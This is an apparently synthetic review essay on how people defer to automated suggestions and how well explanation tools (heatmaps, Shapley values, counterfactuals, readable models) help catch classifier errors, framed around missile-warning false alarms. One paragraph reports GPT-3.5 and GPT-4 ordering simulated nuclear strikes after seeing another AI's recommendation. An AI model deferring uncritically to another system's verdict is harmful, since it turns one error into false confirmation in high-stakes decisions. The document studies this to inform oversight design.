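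People coding medical notes did much better at spotting wrong suggestions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians, 14 of whom were still in medical school, to find the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In one stage, most of the clinicians worked on notes in which software had already marked about three quarters of the terms. When the software had attached the wrong concept to a term, the median clinician accepted the error 17 percent of the time.

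Individuals ranged from 8 percent to 58 percent, and this had little to do with how good they were at the task. Ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence" for a patient's persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines that concept as mental perseverance and they could have read the definition by clicking a button. One group also saw flags for high and low confidence beside the suggestions. The flags made no noticeable difference, and the users said they hardly looked at them.

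The more worrying result was that clinicians with the suggestions found 58 percent of the terms that the software had not marked, while those without suggestions found 74 percent. Compared with their own earlier work on similar terms, people with suggestions found 12 percent fewer on average, and people without them found 4 percent more. None of the clinicians with suggestions noticed the decline. In the exit survey, they all said the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining terms, and one said they had freed up attention for the unmarked text.

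This casts some doubt on the hope that warning crews would use the time saved by a filter to study the remaining tracks. The clinicians had the same opportunity and believed they were using it. It might help if people made their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Levy and colleagues suggest something similar for coding, where one person would work without the software's suggestions and a second would then add anything missing.

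In an earlier stage of the study, clinicians chose from a list of ten suggested concepts or searched for a better one. They quickly learned which terms the software handled badly, and when it failed on one of those, they searched for an alternative more than 80 percent of the time. Then the researchers removed the right answer from some lists where clinicians would have expected to find it. The clinicians searched less often, 73 percent of the time, and labeled 53 percent of these terms correctly, compared with 76 percent for people with intact lists or no lists. A crew could similarly miss a classifier's error on an apparently routine track, however well they know its usual weaknesses.

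One plausible reason the coders accepted so many fewer errors than the radiologists is that a sentence about a cough contradicts a wrong label fairly plainly, whereas a mammogram can support more than one reading. The blank sensors of 1980 and the glint of 1983 differed in much the same way. But clarity cannot be the whole explanation, because many students accepted a wrong diagnosis that the spacecraft readings flatly contradicted.

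People who can see the evidence also sometimes rely on a model too little, as participants did in the earlier test on faked videos.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command comes closest to the situation that critics of opaque warning systems fear. In a survey experiment, 113 people read five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators in plain language. Some were reassuring, such as "no abnormalities", and others were ominous, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had 105 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to read them, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

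Two groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military material, but the researcher controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched all four outcomes. In the other, the AI was badly wrong about one crisis, rating the risk high when the indicators were calm.

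In the fifth crisis the indicators again suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Ordered a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right four times | 31.4% |
| AI that had already failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. Because the groups are small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's effect is wide, from about 5 to 41 percentage points. An effect probably exists, but "more than three times as many" is only a rough estimate of its size.

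Readable data clearly did not prevent deference. The AI had based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it offered no new evidence, though it might have interpreted the indicators better than they did. Someone with four seconds per indicator might reasonably give its assessment some weight. But the AI's record was only four correct assessments, which is compatible at 95 percent confidence with an error rate as high as 53 percent. A strike also didn't require complete deference. Across the experiment, participants tended to strike once they put the chance of an attack above roughly 61 percent, so a person who simply adopted the AI's figure would have been just above that threshold.

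The experiment cannot show whether readable data reduced deference, because nobody saw the AI's assessment without the indicators. More than two thirds of the people with the trusted AI did not strike, perhaps because the indicators were calm. The experiment also did not compare an opaque AI with one that explained itself. Since the AI gave both a probability and a recommendation, the result may partly reflect the familiar harm of command displays.

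The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. A confident intelligence officer who said "67 percent, strike now" might have swayed just as many people, in which case the experiment measured deference to advice in general. The participants were unlike the people who would make such decisions. Their average age was 27, 68 percent reported no relevant expertise, and 9 percent had a military affiliation. Real officials would have far more at stake, which might make them read the indicators more carefully. They would also be under far more stress, and might have relied on the system for years instead of four short exercises.

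The researcher put two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through the same crises. Without the AI's assessment, neither model ordered a strike in the fifth crisis. When shown an assessment from an AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 ordered a strike in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4 in 4 of 10. Both models are now badly out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result is a reason not to let a second AI read the first one's verdict before checking it, since the second may repeat the first one's mistake and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

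The 9.1 percent figure agrees with the spacecraft experiment, where an early failure of the same kind also made people much less likely to follow a wrong aid. But the fifth crisis tested only a false alarm, so the result doesn't show whether participants had learned when to rely on the AI or had simply come to distrust it. Without knowing which, we can't conclude that crews should see their system fail in training. Distinguishing the two would take another crisis in which the AI was right to warn of an attack and the indicators were ambiguous. Hiding the indicators from half of the participants in both crises would also show how much the readable data had helped.

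## Technical tests of explanation tools

In the experiments, people often followed a wrong output even though the evidence against it was on their screens. Explanation tools might help by showing which evidence produced the output, so that people know what to check. For this to work, an explanation has to look different when the output is wrong. It also has to be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model did with its inputs. Researchers can test both properties without human users.

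### Heatmaps

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If S(x) is the model's score for a label such as "missile" and x is the image, then

heatmap value at pixel i = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

A pixel's gradient measures how much the network's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by one unit would raise the score by 0.02, its gradient is about 0.02. Software runs the image through the network, works backward from the score to calculate the gradient for every pixel, and colors the pixels with large values. The gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss important evidence. When a plume is so bright that extra brightness no longer raises the score, the gradient there may be close to zero,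 even though the plume is the reason for the score.

Later methods are meant to fix this. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Grad-CAM works with larger patches of the image. It takes the patterns detected by the network's last image layer, weights each by its effect on the score, adds them up and keeps the positive part.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroys the network's ability to recognize anything, so a faithful heatmap should change completely. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same and looked much like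 the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values were soon scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers of randomization, so a person judging by eye might not have noticed that the network no longer worked.

These results have only partly held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that the output of methods that don't modify the gradients changes when the weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed the test when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

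Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps that had passed revealed wrong outputs. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks flagged were false. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. If heatmaps revealed mistakes, the maps for correct flags should have been more concentrated.

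The concentration of a heatmap was mostly a poor guide to whether a flag was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it separated correct from false flags at the original hospital with scores of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks. The networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, 57 percent of one network's flags were false. Keeping the more confident half cut this to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it to 50 percent. At the original hospital, selecting flags by heatmap slightly raised the share that were false. A check that combined confidence with heatmaps and was set up at the original hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone.

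For the type of network that did this, the reason is partly mathematical. Before the software drops the negative values, the heatmap adds up to the score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the heatmap is not independent evidence about the decision, because it only spreads the score over the image. A confident false positive comes from strong evidence in a plausible place. If a classifier mistook a glint for a rocket plume, for example, the heatmap would probably highlight the glint. The study used only one summary of each heatmap and no human readers, who might notice more, such as that the highlighted spot lies on the edge of a cloud. But that useful evidence would come from the image, and the heatmap would only have shown them where to look.

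### Shapley values

For a table of measurements, the most common tools divide the score among the inputs. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it is a way of sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's score when it receives the real values of the inputs in S and typical values for the rest. In other words, the software replaces typical values with real ones one at a time, measures how much each replacement changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

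Suppose a classifier scores tracks from 0 to 100 using speed, altitude and infrared brightness. These are its scores for one hypothetical track:

| Inputs at their real values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Speed | 10 |
| Altitude | 10 |
| Brightness | 40 |
| Speed and altitude | 34 |
| Speed and brightness | 40 |
| Altitude and brightness | 40 |
| All three | 82 |

Speed, altitude and brightness can be added in six possible orders. Speed adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first. When it comes second, it adds 24 points after altitude and nothing after brightness. It adds 42 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average is (0 + 0 + 24 + 0 + 42 + 42) ÷ 6 = 18. The same calculation gives 18 for altitude and 36 for brightness. The three values add up to 72, the difference between this track's score and a typical track's.

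An operator could easily misread these numbers. Suppose a technician reports that the speed reading is wrong. An operator who subtracts speed's 18 points gets 64, but the table shows that the classifier would give the track only 40 with a typical speed. If the alarm threshold were 50, the operator would keep an alarm that the classifier would have dropped.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this sort of problem is general. Their theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the score's difference from a baseline and which treat the parts of a purely additive model separately. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values. If the model could be any reasonably flexible one, such as a neural network, a user who knows only an input's contribution can't be sure of doing better than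 random guessing at predicting whether raising that input would raise the score. For example, if a model has only one input, that input's contribution is the score minus the average score, which could be the same whether the score is rising or falling at that point.

Contributions could still be useful for the models people actually build, because the theorem concerns the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested them on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change an input or whether the score was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the area around one case, sometimes did better on tables, but no method did better on images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result from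 altering 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP values correlated weakly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28, and not detectably with their direction.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. An operator who doubted the speed reading could rerun the classifier with a typical speed and get 40 at once. A warning display could include a button for this. The main difficulty is that a mixture of real and typical values may be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that a model's training include the altered inputs used to explain it. If engineers trained a classifier with sensors missing at random, its output without the radar data would be more trustworthy.

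### When explanations disagree

Different tools often give different reasons for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 percent had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

Tests of faithfulness can't always settle which explanation is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a classifier starts at 10 points, adds 40 if either of two satellites detects a plume, and adds 30 for high speed. A fast track whose plume both satellites detect scores 80. One explanation names satellite A as the main reason, and another names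 speed.

| Explanation | Score with only that input | Drop when that input is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite A | 50 | 0 |
| Speed | 40 | 30 |

Satellite A is the better explanation if the test is how much of the score an input can produce alone, but speed is better if the test is how much the score depends on the input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. A crew worried about a faulty satellite needs to know what happens to the score without that satellite, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

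Even a single test can rank heatmap methods differently. When a test removes part of an image, it has to fill the gap with something, such as black pixels or noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking depends heavily on which fill is used.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoided some of these problems by using artificial data. They could alter each part of an input cleanly, and they took the resulting change in the model's output as that part's true importance. They then compared the results of nine explanation methods with these values, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match.

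| Data | Best method | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with three inputs | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Black-and-white images | 0.38 (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) | 0.29 | 0.34 |

KernelSHAP is a common way to estimate Shapley values, and RISE covers random parts of the input and records the effect. The results suggest that explanations of a few track measurements can be very accurate, while explanations of raw images and signals are still poor. But some of the low scores arise because the method and the test measure different things. In the three-input example, removing speed, altitude or brightness lowers the model's score by 42, 42 or 48 points, while the exact Shapley values are 18, 18 and 36, so even a perfect Shapley calculation would lose marks on this test.

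### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would flip the verdict. For a table of measurements, software can look for the smallest such change by trying many and rerunning the model. In the three-input example, with an alarm threshold of 50, a typical speed, altitude or brightness would have prevented the alarm on its own. A tool that displayed only one of these changes would be accurate, but might give the impression that the other two inputs didn't matter.

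Counterfactuals seem well suited to second-guessing because they show an operator which readings are worth rechecking, and anyone can confirm them by running the model. They do not show whether the readings are correct.

For images, software has to generate a new picture, which is harder. Neural networks can change their verdict after alterations too slight for a person to notice, and such an alteration explains very little. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a faithful counterfactual has to be a realistic image, very similar images must also receive the new label, and the change must follow the direction in which the model's decision shifts. Researchers can't check these conditions directly, so they use substitutes. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) counts how often the new picture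 flips the model's verdict and how often it also flips the verdict of a copy trained from different starting weights. The second count helps exclude changes that work only because of a quirk in one network, but an operator might need to know about such quirks in the network they are using. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) adds that many methods rely on a separate image generator, which can introduce differences unrelated to the classifier's decision.

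Other tools show similar past cases. The simplest retrieve the stored examples closest to the new one in the model's internal representation. Prototype networks use such comparisons to make the decision itself. In the original design, as *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes it, the network compares each patch of a new image with stored prototypes of each class, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and combines these scores to classify the image. It can then display a prototype beside the patch that matched it best.

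The explanation is faithful in the sense that the comparison is part of the calculation, but it may not mean much to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025) points out that some matched pairs don't look alike to people, and that a similarity score doesn't show whether the match was in color or shape. *Birds look like cars* (2025) calls these networks explainable at most, but not interpretable.

Past cases have an advantage over heatmaps because their outcomes are known. If five of the six past tracks most similar to the current one turned out to be sunlight on clouds, an operator has a reason for doubt without understanding the classifier. However, a model that misjudges a track would also select the cases for comparison. If it represents sunlight on clouds much as it represents a launch, it will retrieve past launches even when the track is only sunlight.

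### Radar images of ten vehicles

The MSTAR collection shows what these tools can do in practice. The US military released these radar images of ten types of military vehicle in the 1990s, and researchers still use them to test automatic recognition. Neural networks now identify about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but much of that accuracy is possible even without the vehicle in the image.

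In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Evidently, each vehicle's training and test images share some quirk of the surrounding ground, known as clutter.

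As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues had warned about reliance on clutter in 2004 and 2005, well before anyone applied heatmaps to the problem. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6 percent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) then used Shapley values to measure the contributions of the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of the total. The network that relied on clutter most was also the most accurate on the test set, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked it. The paper traced part of the problem to the ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the clutter's, which was characteristic of each vehicle and much the same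 in training and testing.

A network that relied on the background would become less accurate once the vehicles moved to new terrain. Shaya tested this on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles in several kinds of terrain. A network that got 97 percent right in familiar terrain got only 23 percent right in new terrain. When he trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, it got 31 percent right in the new terrain, so the background had been lowering its accuracy. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on photographs.

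Attribution methods thus helped researchers confirm and measure a fault that simpler tests could also expose. They can also mislead designers. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some radar images, attributes this to the way radar forms an image, and offers a method that keeps the highlighting on the target. This is an improvement if the network used the target, but it would hide a fault if the network used the background. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, people can mark where a target is but not what a model relied on, so a test that rewards highlighting the target will penalize a heatmap that accurately shows a model relying on something else.

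The MSTAR case is good evidence that explanation tools help designers before deployment, when they have thousands of images with known answers and time to retrain the network without the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes software that groups heatmaps from many images to reveal the strategies a model has learned. Even designers can't rely on such tools alone, because *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that attribution methods miss some kinds of shortcut.

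An operator during an alarm has one heatmap and very little time. Suppose an operator using Heiligers and Huizing's network rejected every label whose heatmap fell on the clutter. If the ten vehicles were equally common, the operator would reject about 60 percent of the labels, although only 2.4 percent were wrong. At least 96 percent of the rejected labels would be correct. The heatmaps would reveal a real weakness, the network's reliance on clutter, but the network relied on clutter for many correct labels too.

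A simpler warning might serve the operator better. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types seen from the test angle and 10 types seen only from an angle 45 degrees away. At the test angle, the networks correctly identified 69 percent of images of the 30 types but only 9 percent of images of the other 10, and they mistook nine tenths of the latter for one of the 30. He proposes comparing the angle of each new image with the angles in the training set and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A missile-warning display could similarly show how far a track is from the closest launch in the training data, which would be useful for new foreign missiles.

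### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, users don't know which tenth. She also shows two heatmaps of one photograph of a dog, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network used them.

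Rudin also describes a real case of the broken-leg problem. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime in its predictions. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing, though the omission would be obvious in a readable model.

One popular kind of readable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up separate parts:

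score = f₁(speed) + f₂(altitude) + f₃(brightness) + terms for selected pairs

An engineer can plot each part as a curve or a surface. Without the pair terms, an operator could correct exactly for a bad speed reading by replacing its part of the sum.

Rudin claims that readable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Recent evidence mostly supports her. Krishnamoorthy's *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested a compact readable model on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. The model had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect than well-tuned opaque models, and its average accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of theirs, measured by AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one). In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation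 Models* (2026), the Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable model, outranked XGBoost, a standard opaque one, on tasks that involved estimating a quantity rather than sorting cases into categories.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one, which means the readable model put about a fifth more pairs of cases in the wrong order. The paper concludes that an opaque model with explanations can keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown.

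Rudin's claim is strongest for data like the track measurements that False Track Reduction uses. But AUC averages over every alarm threshold, and a warning center cares about the few that miss almost no launches. Two models with nearly equal AUC could produce very different numbers of false alarms at those thresholds. Only a comparison on real tracks would show whether the claim holds for the program, and public accounts of the program don't mention one.

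These models may also be less readable than their name suggests. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that the surfaces for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's model restricts each surface to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, it performed as well as models without pair terms and nearly as well as those with them.

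Researchers largely don't know how much accuracy, if any, image models lose when they are made interpretable. Rudin argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports a radar-image classifier that is both accurate and transparent. But *Birds look like cars* notes that nobody has trained prototype networks on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, so researchers can't compare them with ordinary networks on the usual tests. It also isn't settled whether people can interpret prototype networks.

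### Showing each sensor's contribution

A display could show how much each sensor contributed to the score even if the classifier stayed opaque. There are two ways to do this, and they may look identical on the screen.

In one design, a single model combines all the data, and a tool such as SHAP then divides the score among the sensors. These contributions have the same problem as the 18 points for speed, because sensors can affect the score jointly. Li and colleagues found such joint effects in all eight of their networks. Vehicle and clutter together added more to the score than the sum of their separate effects. If a sensor turns out to be faulty, subtracting its contribution may therefore give the wrong score.

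In the other design, engineers build a separate model for each sensor, and the display combines their results by a fixed rule. Bayes' rule provides one. If the sensors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The two tracks with equal scores from the earlier example would look like this, where each point stands for a factor of ten:

| | Infrared | Radar | Total |
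|---|---|---|---|
| First track | +3.3 | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| Second track | +0.7 | +1.3 | 2.0 |

A crew can see at once that the sensors conflict on the first track and agree on the second. If the infrared sensor proves faulty, the crew can delete its column and the remaining number is still correct. But separate models can't learn patterns that span both sensors, and the total will be overconfident if the sensors tend to make the same errors.

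Neither design shows why the infrared model gave +3.3, so a crew would still have to look at the image to tell a plume from a glint. The designs also would not have exposed the MSTAR shortcut, because the vehicle and the clutter came from the same radar.

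## Experiments with people who were shown explanations

An explanation can accurately describe a classifier's calculation and still leave a warning crew accepting the same false alarms. Many researchers who tested explanation tools on people measured trust, satisfaction or average accuracy, all of which can rise without people getting better at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

Average accuracy is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a machine is right 75 percent of the time, and an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong outputs. Right outputs are three times as common, so average accuracy rises by 5 points (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10). In the earlier worked example, where only 29 percent of alarms were real, the same explanation would lower accuracy by about 4 points, and the new errors would be false alarms that the crew believed.

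Experiments can avoid this problem by measuring how often people accept right outputs separately from how often they reject wrong ones. If an explanation raises one rate and lowers the other by about as much, it has probably just changed how willing people are to agree.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence for explanation tools comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had a whole shift of workers inspect pictures of 200 products for missing, wrong or faulty components. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI located the defect. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0 percent of the defects, compared with 82.0 percent for workers with only the score.

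In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each, again with or without heatmaps.

| Task and display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| X-rays, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| X-rays, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on both measures, so the heatmaps helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones. They also worked just as fast, at about five seconds a picture.

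The result rests on very few AI mistakes, though. The published percentages fit an AI that was wrong about only five of the 200 products, with three false alarms and two missed defects. If so, workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of the 130 wrong outputs they saw, and workers without them accepted 15 of 110. That difference is large, but it might have been larger or smaller if the AI had been wrong about five other products. The AI alone found 92.9 percent of the defects, so a worker who always copied it would have found as many as the workers with heatmaps did. Part of the benefit came from workers with heatmaps overruling the AI less often when it was right.

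The radiologists' results are more mixed. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. Both groups found 90.4 percent of the lesions, so the whole gain came from healthy X-rays, where mistaken diagnoses fell from about 32 to 23 percent. Fewer false alarms with no extra misses would help a warning center. But the radiologists improved by agreeing more often with a machine that was usually right, and they rejected slightly fewer of its errors. The percentages are again consistent with only five wrong outputs, and the small drop in rejections could be chance.

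*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes an experiment in which neurosurgeons gained even less from heatmaps. Thirty-five of them read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 percent, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

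*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the predictions came with heatmaps that might have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the 2.2-point difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

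### When the explanation points to the wrong place

A heatmap can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied this case with a simulated AI, which let them control the verdict and the explanation separately. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a mold of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. The AI first gave its verdict, and in half of the experiment it also drew a red box around any fault it reported.

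Thirty people took part in the second and harder of two experiments. The table gives the percentage of molds that they judged wrongly.

| AI's verdict | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", correct, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty", correct, box somewhere else | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Faulty", incorrect | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| "Okay", correct, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |
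| "Okay", incorrect, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. A well-placed box made people much more likely to accept a correct verdict, but boxes had no detectable effect on how often people rejected an incorrect one.

Whether the boxes helped overall depends on how the cases are weighted. If the five kinds of case count equally, people made errors about 23 percent of the time with or without boxes. But well-placed boxes were much more common than misplaced ones in the experiment, so over all the molds people saw, errors fell from 24.3 percent without boxes to 12.5 percent with them. For molds that the AI correctly called faulty, boxes would reduce errors until more than half of them were misplaced, if people kept trusting them as much.

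Eye tracking showed that when the box was misplaced, most participants checked it, saw an intact bar, and then searched the rest of the mold for only 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. They looked at the real fault in 54 percent of these cases, compared with 75 percent when there was no box. Many had correctly rejected the explanation but mistakenly took this to mean that the verdict was wrong too.

A warning crew could make the same mistake with a real launch. If the classifier detected a rocket plume but the heatmap highlighted a bright cloud beside it, a careful officer who checked the cloud would have a reason to dismiss the warning. Checking a bad explanation can therefore lead a crew to miss a real launch, although it can also prevent a false alarm.

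The five-second limit makes this one of the more relevant experiments for a hurried crew. The boxes cut the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, and people mostly didn't use the time they saved to search further. They might have with a longer limit, but the only benefit of answering early was finishing the experiment sooner.

### Explanations that make errors easier to accept

Examples from the training data can make a wrong answer look a little more reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people, who saw handwritten digits and the labels that a neural network had given them. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label was correct. Some also saw the three training images that the network treated as most similar. When the network had misread a 6 as a 0, for instance, these were zeros that looked rather like sixes.

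When shown the examples, people rated wrong labels 1.82 on average instead of 1.62 in the first experiment, and 1.40 instead of 1.24 in the second. Their ratings of right labels hardly changed. These effects are small, and a rating below 2 still means people clearly disagreed with the label. Ford and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accept or reject a label, so the examples may not have changed any decisions. But almost everyone can read a digit, while an officer looking at an ambiguous infrared image has less basis for rejecting a label when shown three past launches that resemble the image.

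In these experiments, people's trust in the network was a poor guide to how well they judged its labels. People who saw the network make more errors trusted it less, but they rated wrong labels as slightly more correct. The average rating for wrong labels was 1.23 when 3 percent of the labels were wrong and 1.99 when 60 percent were.

A fully readable model can also make errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the formula. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, which gave a far too high price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price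 less than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States and got the same result.

The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. Two later experiments fit that explanation. When people estimated the prices before they saw the model, those with the formula did no worse than the others. The difference essentially disappeared when a message in red pointed out the strange mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both remedies look practical for a warning center, but the message in the experiment appeared only beside apartments that really were strange. An automatic detector of unusual tracks would also flag many ordinary launches, and a crew might learn to ignore it.

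These results weaken the case for Rudin's advice to use readable models when the stakes are high, at least if the reader is the person on duty. They don't weaken the case for giving designers readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their trick apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the predicted price for each bathroom. An engineer would want to find that kind of weakness before a system enters service.

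Good explanations can persuade people even when the AI's answer is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that people would gain little by copying it. About 100 people took part in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the other groups also saw an explanation.

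Explanations did not significantly improve average accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when shown the AI's confidence without an explanation, and 88 percent when words were highlighted as well. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One of the researchers wrote the explanations for the law questions, drawing on a test-preparation book, and wrote an equally fluent argument for each wrong answer.

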